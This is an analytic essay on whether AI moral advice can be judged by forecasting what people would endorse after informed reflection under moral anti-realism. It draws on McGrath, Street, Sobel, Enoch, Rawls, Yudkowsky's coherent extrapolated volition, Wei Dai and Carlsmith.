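# Forecasting what people would endorse on reflection as a test of AI moral advice under moral anti-realism

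## Why moral advice has no answer key, and the proposal to supply one

A moral forecast is a prediction of what people will judge to be right after they have had information, arguments and time to think. It offers one way to grade moral advice, including advice from AI systems, when nobody has an answer key. Suppose a woman asks an AI system whether to move her mother into a care home. Her mother has dementia and wants to stay in her own flat. The system advises the move. A year later, the daughter can find out how often her mother has fallen, what the home has cost and whether her mother has settled, but she cannot look up whether the move was right.

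Some of what the system told her was ordinary prediction, which can later be checked against what happens. In *Sarah McGrath*, an episode of Pierson and Gibert's bioethics podcast, the Princeton philosopher Sarah McGrath distinguishes two ways of taking someone's word on a moral question. In impure moral deference, the adviser knows more of the non-moral facts, as a geriatric nurse knows more about how people with dementia take to a move. In pure moral deference, both parties have the same facts, and one accepts the other's verdict because the other seems to judge better. The daughter may want both kinds of help, but only the moral verdict lacks an answer key. She and her brother could agree on every prediction about falls, costs and their mother's mood and still disagree about how much their mother's wish to stay at home should count, and another year of data on falls would not settle that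 disagreement.

### Realism, anti-realism and where the line falls

Moral realists hold that the daughter's question nevertheless has a right answer. Philosophers use "realism" in several ways, but here moral realism is the view that there are stance-independent moral facts, which hold whatever anyone, real or idealized, thinks or feels about them. Moral anti-realism is the view that there are no such facts. If realism is true, the daughter might be obliged to keep her mother at home even if she, her mother and every well-informed, patient person who studied the case concluded the opposite.

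Anti-realists agree on that denial but on little else. Subjectivists hold that a moral judgment reports the speaker's own attitude, so "moving her would be wrong" means roughly "I disapprove of moving her". Ideal-observer theorists appeal to the attitudes of an idealized judge. In Roderick Firth's 1952 version, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism*, the judge is omniscient, disinterested and dispassionate. A related view replaces the judge with the person herself, fully informed and done reflecting. Constructivists, as PhilPapers' *Moral constructivism* defines them, hold that a moral judgment is correct because it results from a suitable procedure, normally some form of correct practical reasoning. Expressivists deny that moral judgments are beliefs. They hold that a person who calls the move wrong expresses an attitude or a plan, such as the plan not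 to go through with it. Error theorists think that people mean to state facts when they talk about right and wrong but always fail, much as an atheist thinks that believers are sincere but mistaken when they say that God loves them.

Ideal-observer and constructivist views fit awkwardly into this scheme. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) takes the core of realism to be that moral claims purport to report facts and that some of them are true, which makes independence from human attitudes optional. Some self-described realists are therefore willing to consider views built on idealized judges. Others reply that a fact that depends on us in that way is not the fact they were asking about. Another encyclopedia entry, *Realism Moral* (2014), lists as one realist option the view that being valuable is being the object of a preference that would survive full information.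 Firth called his theory objectivist because it doesn't require an ideal observer to exist, only that there be a truth about how one would respond.

This report follows *Moral Stance-Independence*, in which Cuneo calls a fact stance-independent, roughly, if a full account of what it consists in can leave out attitudes, "whether actual or counterfactual". Views that rest moral facts on what an idealized person would approve therefore count as anti-realist. This matters in practice because if ideal reflection makes a judgment correct, someone who studies how people reflect is at least studying the right sort of thing, whereas if the judgment is correct or incorrect whatever anyone would conclude, their reflection is at most evidence.

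### The missing independent check

When a weather app predicts rain in the next half hour, its user can go outside and check. McGrath uses this example in the podcast interview, along with cobblers, whose customers can judge the shoes without knowing any theory of shoemaking. There is no such simple way to check whether Peter Singer, a utilitarian, or Christine Korsgaard, a Kantian, is more reliable on moral questions, since they start from different theories and reach different verdicts. A listener who hoped for something better than her own moral judgment has to use that judgment to choose between them.

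We can check the app's forecasts against the weather, which is an independent check because it does not rely on the same kind of expertise. McGrath argued in a 2008 paper that moral expertise has no such check, or at least none that is not itself seriously controversial. Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, explains why the controversy is such a serious problem. People who disagree about a moral question often disagree just as much about the surrounding questions and about who the experts are, so a layperson has nothing undisputed to start from. Sherman (2014), in *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages*, highlights McGrath's other reason, which is that moral philosophers have examined these questions thoroughly without converging. Some people may still answer moral questions far better than the rest of us, but we would not know who they were.

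McGrath has rightly softened this claim. In the interview, McGrath describes the contrast with other fields as a difference of degree and mentions unrest in a society as some evidence that the society is unjust. Sherman reports that McGrath also concedes that abolitionists had good reason to trust their own judgment over that of opponents with money in the slave trade. Such feedback exists, but it is slow and open to dispute, and it would not help the daughter choose between the care home and the flat.

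McGrath (2011), in *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism*, presented a related unease about moral experts as a problem for realists in particular. Davia and Palmira, in *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer*, set out the reasoning in steps. If moral facts hold independently of us, some people should be better placed than others to discover them, and taking their word should be no stranger than taking a geographer's word that Tartu is in Estonia. Yet it does seem stranger. McGrath's example in the interview is a man who has looked at all the information about factory farming, sees nothing wrong with eating meat, and tells people he is a vegetarian because his wife says that eating meat is immoral. His explanation sounds odd, but it wouldn't if he said he turned left because his wife has the better sense of direction. If every step of the argument holds,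 moral realism is false. McGrath, who thinks that moral questions have objectively correct answers, instead treats the argument as a puzzle that realists have to solve.

The missing check may account for part of the oddness. People would also hesitate to take a geographer's word if nobody could travel to Estonia and geographers disagreed about where it was. Giving up realism does not automatically remove the puzzle. Davia and Palmira argue that it arises for any view on which the answer to a moral question does not depend on whom you ask, including Korsgaard's constructivism, which McGrath's paper had exempted. McGrath comes close to agreeing in the interview, saying that if a procedure yields the correct answer, some people will carry it out better than others, just as some people are better at mathematics. So an anti-realist can also accept that there are moral experts, provided that something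 other than a stance-independent moral fact determines who the experts are.

In 2007, Michael Cholbi described what he called the credentials problem. People who can already tell good moral advice from bad do not need an expert, while people who do need one know too little to judge whether the advice they get is correct, and so cannot tell whether the adviser is an expert. Pierson and Gibert contrast this with navigation. Someone with a terrible sense of direction can still recognize a good navigator by whether they reach the destination. Someone with poor moral judgment will tend to pick advisers who share it, because their advice will seem right. A daughter who asks two AI systems the same question and gets opposite answers is in the same position. She is likely to be more impressed by the answer she was already leaning towards, and if her leaning is a bad one, the comparison has made things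 worse.

### Changing what the advice has to match

The proposal is to judge a piece of moral advice by whether it matches what people would endorse after informed reflection, rather than by whether it is true. Researchers would find this out by having people reflect and recording their conclusions.

Reflective endorsement is a judgment that a person stands by after informed and careful reflection. Under the proposal, a moral expert is a person or system that accurately forecasts reflective endorsement. The reflection has to follow a reflection procedure, a specified process of information, argument, discussion and time that ends with a recorded judgment. Deliberative polls, which survey a random sample of people before and after briefing and discussion, are an existing example.

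In the daughter's case, the AI system might begin by stating a 70% probability that, after a month spent on the question, she will judge that she ought to move her mother. During that month she visits two care homes, reads the research on how people with dementia fare after a move, listens to her brother, who opposes the move, and talks to families who chose each way. At the end she writes down what she thinks she ought to do. Her answer alone is little evidence of whether 70% was a good forecast. Several hundred such forecasts, each with a recorded answer, would be much better evidence, because about seven in ten of the judgments to which the system gave 70% should have come out as predicted. The forecast could instead be about the judgment of her whole family or of a random sample of adults, and what a good score means depends heavily on that choice.

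A record like that would meet McGrath's demand in one respect, because a person needs no moral expertise to compare the forecasts with the answers, just as the owner of the weather app needs no meteorology. It would also ease the credentials problem, since somebody with poor moral judgment can still read a track record. But the record would measure skill at forecasting endorsement, so a realist could accept every score in it and still ask whether the people who reflected got the answer right.

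Philosophers have used reflection in a similar way before, usually as a sign of the truth. Pierson and Gibert quote a passage from McGrath's book *Moral Knowledge* that is very close to the proposal. McGrath writes that if you and I have often disagreed about moral questions, and I have usually come round to your view "after further reflection, experience, or discussion", it may become reasonable for me to think that you are more likely than I am to be right about the questions on which we still disagree. Lackey discusses Linda Zagzebski's account of authority, on which I may be justified in believing what another person believes if I conscientiously judge that doing so is more likely to give me a belief that survives my own reflection than working the matter out for myself. Lackey objects that a person who grew up among white supremacists may find that their teachings survive her reflection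 very well.

*Future Selves and Present Moral Philosophers* (Lohmar, 2021) considers how individuals approach serious moral decisions. Before answering, people usually gather facts, weigh considerations, compare similar cases, look for their own biases and talk to people whose judgment they respect. Lohmar argues that they do this because they expect their later self to answer more accurately. He argues that this is not just the later self flattering itself, because people expect the improvement beforehand, outsiders also find it plausible, and people can often name afterwards the specific mistake they had been making, such as a consideration they had missed.

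Lohmar holds that the later self is more accurate about a moral question that has a correct answer, and in McGrath's passage a friend whose views I repeatedly come to share is more likely to be right. The proposal keeps the later self and a track record but drops the claim that either tracks a stance-independent moral fact. Anti-realists can therefore adopt it, but they need a new explanation of why reflection deserves deference, since the usual one is that reflection brings people closer to the truth.

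The reflection that anyone can arrange also differs from the reflection philosophers have in mind when they write about idealized judges. The measured target is the judgment people give at the end of a reflection procedure that was actually run, such as the judgment the daughter writes down after her month. The ideal target, which nobody can observe, is the judgment they would give after reflection without limits of time, information or reasoning.

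## Which anti-realist views support the target

An anti-realist who wants to count accurate moral forecasting as moral expertise can argue as follows.

1. There are no stance-independent moral facts.
2. So far as anything is morally correct, people's attitudes after reflection make it correct.
3. A moral expert is someone who is reliable about what is morally correct.
4. Attitudes after reflection are facts that observation can approach.

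If all four are true, outsiders can check whether someone is a moral expert by comparing that person's verdicts with what people later endorse.

The second premise needs its own argument, because denying that there are stance-independent moral facts, as the first premise does, only rules out moral correctness that is independent of anyone's stance. If there are no moral facts at all, reflection cannot make a moral judgment correct. If there are moral facts that depend on minds, they might depend on the attitudes people have now. Suppose the subjectivists are right and "moving her would be wrong" just reports the daughter's present disapproval. She can then find out whether it is true by asking herself today whether she disapproves, and a month of visits to care homes would only tell her what she will be reporting next month.

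The argument also needs "attitudes after reflection" to mean the same thing in the second and fourth premises. Philosophers who hold something like the second premise usually have the ideal target in mind, but researchers can observe only the measured target. The argument links the two targets with the word "approach", but it is hard to show that a month of reflection approaches an endpoint nobody has ever seen.

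### Who can accept that reflection makes a judgment correct

Ideal-observer theorists can accept the second premise almost unchanged, but they may mean someone else's reflection. Firth's ideal observer knows everything and has no stake in the outcome, whereas the daughter has a large stake and after a month will know only somewhat more than she did. Someone who agreed with Firth would do better to forecast what well-informed strangers would conclude.

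Full-information theorists start from the actual person. In the usual version, as Sobel (2009) describes it in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, what is good for a person is determined by what she would prefer if she had full information about the world and about what each option would be like to live through. Richard Brandt, David Lewis and Michael Smith defended versions of this approach, but its defenders disagree about how much to idealize the person. On Sobel's reading, Lewis requires only that she imagine her options with complete accuracy, which is much less demanding than knowing every fact.

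These theories support the second premise less directly than they appear to, because many of them are about well-being. The approach goes back to John Stuart Mill's test, which compares two options by what people acquainted with both would prefer, leaving moral considerations aside. In the care-home case, such a test would show what is good for the mother. But the daughter wants to know what she ought to do, which also depends on her brother's interests and her own. Sobel thinks the reasoning carries over from well-being to reasons for action, which are closer to morality, but an anti-realist who applies it to morality still has to defend the step from reasons for action to morality.

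Constructivists seem likely to support the proposal, since they already tie correctness to a procedure. In the philosopher Sharon Street's version, the test is each person's own values. She defines something as a reason for a person if the judgment that it is a reason withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of that person's other judgments about reasons (quoted in Guardo, *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality*). *Towards a semantics for metanormative constructivism* (Schwartz and Velasco, 2018) describes the central idea as a practical point of view and what follows from it.

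What follows from the daughter's values may differ from what she will say at the end of the month. Suppose she thinks that a promise to a parent binds even when it becomes hard to keep, but has forgotten that she once promised never to move her mother without her mother's consent. She might reflect for a month, never recall the promise, and endorse the move. An adviser who reminded her of the promise and said that, given her own values, she should not move her mother could be right by Street's standard, but it would lose points if it had also forecast that she would oppose the move. For a constructivist of this kind, then, recorded judgments are fairly good evidence about what is correct, since the person reflecting is the one whose values are in question, but they do not settle it.

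Expressivists have more trouble, because predicting that one will approve of the move is a belief about one's future psychology, which is different from disapproving of the move now. The daughter can accept a 95% forecast that she will approve of the move by the end of the month and still disapprove of it today. She may suspect that exhaustion will change her mind. This is no more inconsistent than a former smoker predicting that he will be smoking again by Christmas without planning to start.

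She could close the gap by also planning to do whatever she would endorse after reflection of a kind she trusts. The forecast would then bear directly on what to do. But for an expressivist that plan is itself a moral commitment, and someone could reject it without misunderstanding anything about morality. Kurth discusses a related case in *Expressivism and Innocent Mistakes*. Allan Gibbard, who analyses moral judgments as plans, holds that I can agree that your plan makes sense, since you got it from an adviser you trust, and still insist that it is incorrect because you chose a bad adviser. Gibbard could say the same if the adviser were an AI system with a superb forecasting record. Philosophers dispute how far Gibbard's theory can account for mistaken moral judgments, and Kurth is responding to Steve Daskal's argument that it has significant limitations.

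Error theorists think that nothing is morally right or wrong, so if they accept the third premise, they must conclude that there are no moral experts. An error theorist still has to decide what to do about her own mother, and she may well care about making a decision she won't disown in a year. A good forecast would help her do that, so for her the target is a practical substitute for moral correctness. She can check how well an adviser predicts endorsement, though she wouldn't consider that skill moral expertise in the literal sense.

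### Why reflection, and not just what people think now?

Anti-realists who accept the second premise have to explain why it mentions reflection. In "Why Idealize?" (2005), the philosopher David Enoch argued that most of them can't. People replace a watch's battery because the time doesn't depend on the watch, and a working watch is more likely to show it. If the time were whatever the watch showed, a new battery would be pointless. Enoch thinks that improving people's attitudes with information and careful thought likewise makes sense because it helps them find an answer that doesn't depend on those attitudes, but these anti-realists deny that there is such an answer.

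Sobel reports that theorists therefore face a dilemma. If they let actual desires determine what is good, their rationale is simple but their results are hopeless. Such a theory implies, for instance, that if a woman desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, doing so would be good for her, even if she doesn't know that they are incompatible and would be miserable. If theorists appeal to informed desires instead, they get better results but lose the rationale. Enoch doesn't think better results are reason enough to do this, because a theorist could design any number of theories to give the answers we already want. Lewis had pointed out that people who are unsure whether something is good for them do try to imagine it more fully. Enoch answers that they do so because they implicitly believe in an independent order of values, even if that belief is false.

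Sobel replies that information lets a desire be about the option as it really is. Someone who wants to marry a man she has badly misjudged wants the marriage as she falsely imagines it. Sobel compares this to a careful test of which ice cream a person likes best. The testers have her cleanse her palate between flavours, vary the order, and can run the test double-blind so that nobody steers the result. They have good reasons for each step even if no flavour is best independently of what she likes. The independent facts the test must get right are about what each flavour tastes like. Henry Sidgwick had already described the ideal in the nineteenth century as a "perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual" of what getting the desired thing would be like.

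Sobel also denies that actual desires are the default for anyone who thinks value depends on desire. Travellers ask local people which restaurants are good, and it would be very odd for them to refuse to ask because they do not yet have the desires they would form after hearing the answer. Enoch argues against this defence in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

Sobel's defence justifies some parts of a reflection procedure better than others. It explains why the daughter should visit the two homes and read the research, since these show her what a move would be like for her mother. It gives her much less reason to spend an evening listening to her brother argue. He may tell her nothing new about either home, and he is trying to change how much weight she gives to her mother's wishes. A constructivist can justify listening to him by appealing to the daughter's own standards. She already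 thinks that some of her opinions are hasty or one-sided, so by her own values she has reason to hear an opponent out. This is a decent answer for the daughter, but a weaker one for people who place no value on hearing the other side.

According to Sobel, Enoch concedes that the objection does not damage a revisionary theory, which admits that ordinary thought about value is confused and offers a replacement that keeps what it can. The proposal to grade advice by reflective endorsement can be presented as a revisionary theory. Its defenders can grant that people who ask whether a move is right usually want a truth that does not depend on them, and say that a forecast of endorsement is the closest thing anyone can check. They then have to show that the replacement is worth having, which is a different burden from the one Enoch's objection imposes.

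### A perfect forecast for Caligula

The third premise has troubling consequences when the person reflecting is cruel, even though it looks like a harmless definition. Philosophers discuss Gibbard's ideally coherent Caligula, a character based on the Roman emperor, who wants above all for other people to suffer. This character knows all the facts and his values are consistent, so more thought would uncover no mistake and would not change his mind. Guardo reports that Humean constructivists, including Street, hold that such a person is entirely possible and would have conclusive reasons to torture others for fun.

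An AI adviser could correctly forecast, with 99% confidence, that this Caligula will endorse torturing a prisoner after unlimited reflection. Read as claims about each person's own reflection, the second and third premises imply that the adviser has shown moral expertise, but most people would say that it had encouraged a torturer.

Street accepts that Caligula could have reasons to torture even after reflection, but denies that real people are like him. In a passage that Guardo quotes, Street writes that similarities in people's reasons ultimately depend on "the existence of a shared human nature". Almost everyone minds other people's pain to some degree, so real people seldom reach Caligula's conclusion on reflection. A constructivist can add that Caligula's reasons to torture give nobody else a reason to let him. His prisoners and nearly everyone else have excellent reasons, given their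 own values, to lock him up, and the company that runs the AI adviser has excellent reasons to switch it off.

The reply is consistent, but it gives an adviser nothing to tell Caligula himself. People go to a moral adviser partly to hear when what they want is wrong, and they expect the adviser to be able to say so even if they would never agree. The same problem arises in ordinary cases, such as a son who thinks honestly for a month and still puts his inheritance ahead of his mother's wish to stay at home.

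Korsgaard's Kantian constructivism avoids this problem. As Guardo explains, Korsgaard holds that certain moral judgments are true relative to every possible normative point of view. If so, Caligula is wrong by standards he is already committed to, and flawless reflection would show him that. But an actual Caligula might never find his mistake. Scoring advisers against his recorded judgment would then reward the one that predicted the mistake and penalize the one that identified it.

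The adviser could instead forecast what other people, such as a random sample of adults, would endorse on reflection. It would then tell Caligula that nearly all of them would condemn the torture. This works as long as cruelty is rare among the people in the sample. In a town where most people grew up with white supremacist teachings, as in Lackey's example, an accurate forecast of the townspeople's considered judgment could be appalling.

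The remaining option is to give up the third premise and treat skill at forecasting endorsement as one part of being a good moral adviser. There is an independent reason to do so. A statistician might predict the daughter's conclusion very well from her age, her income and how far she lives from her mother, without any view about what matters in the case. Few people would call that statistician a moral expert, and the daughter would probably want reasons as well as a 70% forecast. An expressivist can accept all of this, since predicting that she will endorse the advice is different from approving of it. However, the argument then shows only that one part of moral expertise can be checked.

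### What such an adviser would be for

The blogger known as Bentham's Bulldog defends the fourth premise in *Can AI do philosophy?*, a 2026 guest post for the research organisation Forethought. Bentham's Bulldog argues that AI systems may become good at philosophy even though most philosophical answers cannot be verified, partly because humans already seem to know unverifiable things. A critic might object that humans have a head start in ethics if moral truths are truths about human attitudes. Bentham's Bulldog replies that this would make ethics easier for AI, because what people would care about in certain counterfactual settings is verifiable.

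This is right about the measured target but not the ideal one. Bentham's Bulldog also points out that the claim that moral facts are just facts about idealized attitudes presumably can't be verified. Even many correct forecasts would not add support for the second premise.

Klincewicz and Frank (2018), in *Making Metaethics Work for AI*, doubt that an anti-realist has any reason to build a moral adviser. They think anti-realism is the less risky assumption for engineers, since an adviser built to discover moral facts might get them wrong, and there is no agreed method for finding them. But they compare the realist's adviser to a moral microscope and the anti-realist's to an automated food critic. A diner can ignore the critic because the diner's own taste is what ultimately matters, and the daughter could likewise ignore the adviser and follow her own intuitions.

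The comparison works well against an adviser that only offers opinions, but much less well against one that makes forecasts. Diners would have good reason to read a critic who could tell them what they themselves would like after tasting everything. Klincewicz and Frank allow that an AI adviser could usefully supply empirical information, such as the likely consequences of an action. What the daughter would conclude after a month of reflection is also empirical information, and it is useful to her if she cares about what she would conclude, as most people do at least a little.

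They also argue that without mind-independent moral facts, moral beliefs are hard to distinguish from moral biases. One of their examples is an experiment about a disease expected to kill 600 people. People prefer saving 200 for certain to a one-in-three chance of saving everyone when the options are described in terms of lives saved, but they prefer the gamble when the same options are described in terms of deaths. An anti-realist who accepts the second premise can still call this a bias. Researchers can show the same person both descriptions, explain that they are equivalent, and see which choice, if either, she stands by.

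Engineers also have to give the adviser some foundational values, and in the same paper Klincewicz and Frank expect these to be the values of the engineers' own place and time, so that the adviser merely confirms what its users already believe. This objection is harder to answer. A forecaster needs fewer built-in values because it takes its answers from the people who reflect, but somebody still has to make decisions that are not morally neutral about what counts as reflection, including which facts go into the briefing and who gets to argue.

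Wei Dai (2025), in *Please, Don't Roll Your Own Metaethics*, objects to confidently building on any metaethical theory. As an intern in a company's cryptography department, Wei Dai quickly broke a random-number generator that a confident colleague had designed for a product. Cryptographers learn from such failures not to deploy their own untested inventions. Philosophical theories are rarely refuted so clearly, because a determined defender can always accept a theory's strange implications. The warning applies to building highly consequential systems on a theory of what morality is, not to thinking up new theories.

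In the discussion under the post, Wei Dai explains how a wrong assumption about moral realism could be disastrous. If realism is true, an AI should discover and follow objective moral truths rather than be fitted to human values. If realism is false, building an AI to follow such truths would be the disaster. A third danger comes from noncognitivism, the family of views that includes expressivism. Wei Dai takes it to imply that people can't be wrong about their values, so a designer who assumed it would see no need for AI to help people think. Gibbard's example of the badly chosen adviser shows that expressivists can call a plan mistaken, but a designer might still carelessly draw Wei Dai's conclusion.

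In *Metaethics and Metaphilosophy as AI Alignment's Central Philosophical Problems*, a draft posted as a comment on the forum LessWrong, Wei Dai uses filial piety in China to show what can happen to values that people never examine. It became steadily more demanding, until a person who cut off some of their own flesh to make a medicinal broth for a sick parent counted as a moral exemplar. Wei Dai suggests that this felt like moral progress to the people involved. People who went through a reflection procedure at the time might well have endorsed the practice, and a forecaster who predicted this would have scored well. One anti-realist replied in the same discussion that there may be no single correct outcome of moral reflection, but there are certainly bad ways to go about it. That seems right, so even an anti-realist needs some standard for judging reflection procedures besides whether people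 accept the results.

How much this counts against the proposal depends on how people use the forecasts. A daughter who reads one alongside advice from her brother and her mother's doctor relies very little on the second premise, whereas an AI system that treated predicted endorsement as its only standard of right action would rely on it entirely. Wei Dai suggests looking for designs that would turn out well, or at least acceptably, under every metaethical position that people seriously hold, including realism.

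### What a realist can accept

A realist rejects the second premise but can still find the forecasts useful if reflection tends to lead people towards the truth. Lohmar's reasons for trusting one's later self are also reasons to think that it does. The realist can also explain the Caligula case most simply, by saying that the forecast was accurate but the torture was wrong.

How useful the forecasts are depends on how reliably reflection reaches the truth. Suppose that, on a yes-or-no moral question, reflection reaches the true answer with probability *p*, an adviser correctly predicts the outcome of reflection with probability *q*, and the two kinds of error are independent. The adviser's prediction is then true with probability *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*), because it is true when both succeed or both fail. With *p* at 0.8 and *q* at 0.9, the adviser is right 74% of the time. If *p* is 0.5,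 the adviser is right half the time, however well it forecasts. If *p* is 0.4, an adviser that forecasts with 90% accuracy is right 42% of the time and a perfect forecaster only 40%, so better forecasting makes the advice worse. Researchers can estimate *q* from a track record, but to estimate *p* they would need a list of true moral answers, which nobody has.

Street's Darwinian dilemma bears on *p*. In Guardo's reconstruction, it starts from the premise that natural selection has had a tremendous influence on human values. Realists can say that this influence had nothing to do with the moral truth, in which case it would be a remarkable coincidence if our values were anywhere near correct. Or they can say, as Derek Parfit suggested, that we evolved an ability to respond to reasons much as cheetahs evolved speed. Street thinks a simpler explanation is better: certain evaluative tendencies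 spread because they led our ancestors to behave in ways that helped them reproduce, whether or not the judgments were true. Street concludes that realists should give up realism. Guardo, who is sympathetic to Street, notes that a realist could instead accept that we are mostly ignorant of the moral truth, which is unpleasant but may be true.

A realist who takes that last option should not expect much from a month of reflection. People reflect largely by testing some of their moral judgments against others, and if their judgments are unreliable as a whole, the ones they keep may be too. A realist who agrees with Parfit can be more hopeful and can treat a well-tested forecast of what people would endorse as some evidence of what is right. The two could agree on every score in the forecasting record and still disagree about whether the daughter should pay any attention to it.

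## Specifying the judgment to be predicted

To keep a forecasting record, forecasters must first specify exactly which judgment each forecast is about. We can write that judgment as J(i, q, R), where i is the person judging, q is the question, and R is the reflection procedure the person completes before answering. In the care home example, i is the daughter, q is whether she ought to move her mother, and R is the month of visits, reading and conversation. J(i, q, R) is what she writes down at the end. The same month might lead her to a different answer if she slept badly or met a different family, so a moral forecast gives a probability to each possible answer.

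People who call a practice acceptable "on reflection" usually specify only q. But a different i or R can produce a different answer, and it is hard to choose either without making a moral judgment.

### Whose reflection counts

The daughter will probably care most about a forecast of her own judgment, but an adviser that forecasts only its user's judgment has no basis for objecting to a user like Caligula. A forecast about a population might instead predict that 60% of adults would endorse the move after R. Researchers could also pick a panel of people with good judgment, but they would have to define good judgment without assuming answers to the moral questions.

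Rawls (1951) made a careful attempt at this in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls (1921—2002)*, it was his first published article and came out of a dissertation seeking a general method of making moral decisions, at a time when most philosophers were analysing moral words. Rawls's panel consists of "competent moral judges". They need only normal intelligence, and they know the facts of the case and what an average person knows about the world. They look for reasons on both sides, reconsider when they hear new ones, and try to allow for their own prejudices. They can imagine what each person involved stands to lose, and give each interest the care they would give their own.

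Rawls insisted that nobody may define competent judges by the verdicts they reach. He wanted to support moral principles by showing that competent judges' decisions fit them, and his argument would be circular if judges counted as competent because they accepted the principles. The same rule would help a forecaster. For example, a researcher recruiting a panel on animal experiments could test applicants on the facts, but couldn't reject anyone for approving of the experiments.

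The rule doesn't make the panel morally neutral, because giving every interest the care one gives one's own is a demanding moral ideal. Many thoughtful people think they owe more to their own children than to strangers. Alican (2017), in *Rawls's Justification Model for Ethics*, complains that Rawls's results were from the beginning more doctrinaire than his method should have allowed. Whether or not that is fair to Rawls, panelists chosen for their sympathy will probably reach more sympathetic verdicts than other people would.

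Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, chose the whole of humanity instead. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposes that a future superintelligent AI should begin by working out what humans would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had developed further together. The AI would act where these extrapolated wishes agree. Agreement would depend on how strong and clear the wishes are as well as how many people share them, so a weak and confused wish held by 60% of people might lose to a strong and clear one held by 10%. Yudkowsky was already revising these rules when the paper was published.

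*CEV*, an online discussion of the proposal, raises the objection that people agree less the further their wishes are extrapolated, because their ideas of who they would like to be differ more than their everyday wishes do. It might therefore be better to find common ground first and extrapolate from that. A forecaster of public judgment has to make a similar choice, because asking a thousand people to reflect separately and counting their answers may give a different result from asking them to agree on a starting point and then reflect together.

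Some of those with the most at stake cannot reflect at all. The daughter's mother has dementia and could not get through the month of reading and visits. Yudkowsky worried about infants and people with Alzheimer's disease for this reason. He thought that extrapolating an infant's mind on its own might produce something that never wanted to become a human adult. His answer was to start with the humans alive today and let their extrapolated majority decide whether to give chimpanzees a say. This is hard to avoid in practice, but it means a chimpanzee's interests initially count only as far as humans care about them.

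### What the procedure has to settle

Rawls also set conditions on the judgments themselves. A "considered judgment" must come from someone who neither fears the consequences of giving it nor stands to gain from it. It must concern a real conflict of interests, preferably an ordinary one, and follow a careful inquiry into the facts in which everyone concerned can give their side. The judge must feel certain of it, and competent judges at other times and places must have decided similar cases the same way. Because Rawls wanted to use these judgments to test ethical principles, the judge must not have reached them by systematically applying such principles.

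These conditions would exclude the daughter, who stands to gain a good deal from the decision. They would also exclude most questions on which people want moral advice. In Rawls's example, a third of competent judges decide a case one way, a third decide it the other way, and the rest say they don't know. None of their answers counts as a considered judgment. Excluding such cases makes sense for someone collecting reliable data from which to derive principles, but a forecaster who followed Rawls would discard the hard questions.

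Once the judges had decided the cases, Rawls wanted to find what he called an explication, a set of principles that would lead anyone who applied them intelligently to the judges' verdict in every case. An explication is rather like a forecasting model. But Rawls required principles that an ordinary person could understand and apply, whereas a forecaster could predict the same verdicts with a formula that nobody can interpret.

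Whoever designs R must decide which facts to supply, since the daughter can't read everything about dementia. They might have to choose between another paper on falls and an interview with a resident who hates the home. They must also decide how long she gets to think. In Yudkowsky's example of faster thinking, a person would find a much simpler way to reach a banana after another week on the problem, but moral questions seldom have such a clear goal to show when to stop.

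The specification must also say whether people reflect alone or with others and, if with others, which social influences count. Yudkowsky did not want to extrapolate the person you would become by making all your decisions "alone in a padded cell", partly because people influence each other for the better. They also influence each other for the worse, and he allowed the AI to ignore some social influences, such as the pull of trashy television.

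The last choice is whether the person must endorse R as well as the answer. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred has decided to murder Steve and explains that Steve hurts people. In fact Fred hates Steve, though he believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill. If he hated Steve less, his plan would horrify him. Yudkowsky would leave the murder out of Fred's extrapolated wishes, because the extrapolation should use only the parts of Fred that Fred would want it to use.

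It matters a great deal whether one asks for this endorsement before or after the reflection. In *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at the AI company Anthropic, imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods and reliably turns altruists into egoists. He asks whether reading it belongs in an altruist's ideal reflection. She would refuse to read it beforehand but would be glad afterwards that she had. Approval afterwards is therefore a weak test, since a procedure that changes people's values can also change what they think of the procedure. But requiring approval beforehand would rule out a good deal of moral growth. A man who grew up despising his neighbours might refuse to spend a week with them, yet be grateful for the rest of his life if he did.

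### Why there may be no ideal answer to approximate

A defender of the ideal target could say that these choices stop mattering in the long run. The defender could define the target using a series of procedures R₁, R₂, R₃ and so on, each with more information, time and careful argument than the one before. If the daughter's answers eventually stop changing, and every sensible series leads to the same answer, that answer is the ideal target. If her answers never stop changing, or if two sensible series lead to different answers, there is no single answer she would reach after unlimited reflection.

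Full-information theories assume that there is something a person would endorse if fully informed. As Norlin (1995) explains in a review of an article by Connie Rosati, the fully informed person has to grasp the different ways her life might go, in imagination as well as in thought. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that this version of idealization is unworkable, though he later defended idealization against Enoch. One difficulty is that nobody seems able to take in all these lives from a single point of view. For someone who has farmed pigs for fifty years without questioning it, never having questioned it is part of the experience, and a person who has also absorbed the life of an animal-rights campaigner can't know that from the inside. She could live the lives one after another, but the order might affect what she made of them.

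Rosati adds that even if such a person could exist, it is unclear why anyone should obey her. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, explains Rosati's argument that full-information theories identify a person with her current motives, which may conflict with her ideals about what kind of person to become. Beaulieu replies that the theories can treat those ideals as part of her motivation. That helps with the conflict, but someone still has to decide how much weight to give the ideals.

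In a 2021 essay, Carlsmith takes the worry further by imagining a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This "galaxy Joe" wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of ricocheting light, for reasons he can't explain to the original Joe, who would rather have happy puppies playing in the grass. Galaxy Joe may have discovered something wonderful, or he may have become an alien. If there are no stance-independent moral facts, nothing outside the two of them settles the question. More information won't necessarily settle it either, because someone who thinks that facts alone can't determine what we should want has little reason to expect that knowing all the facts would.

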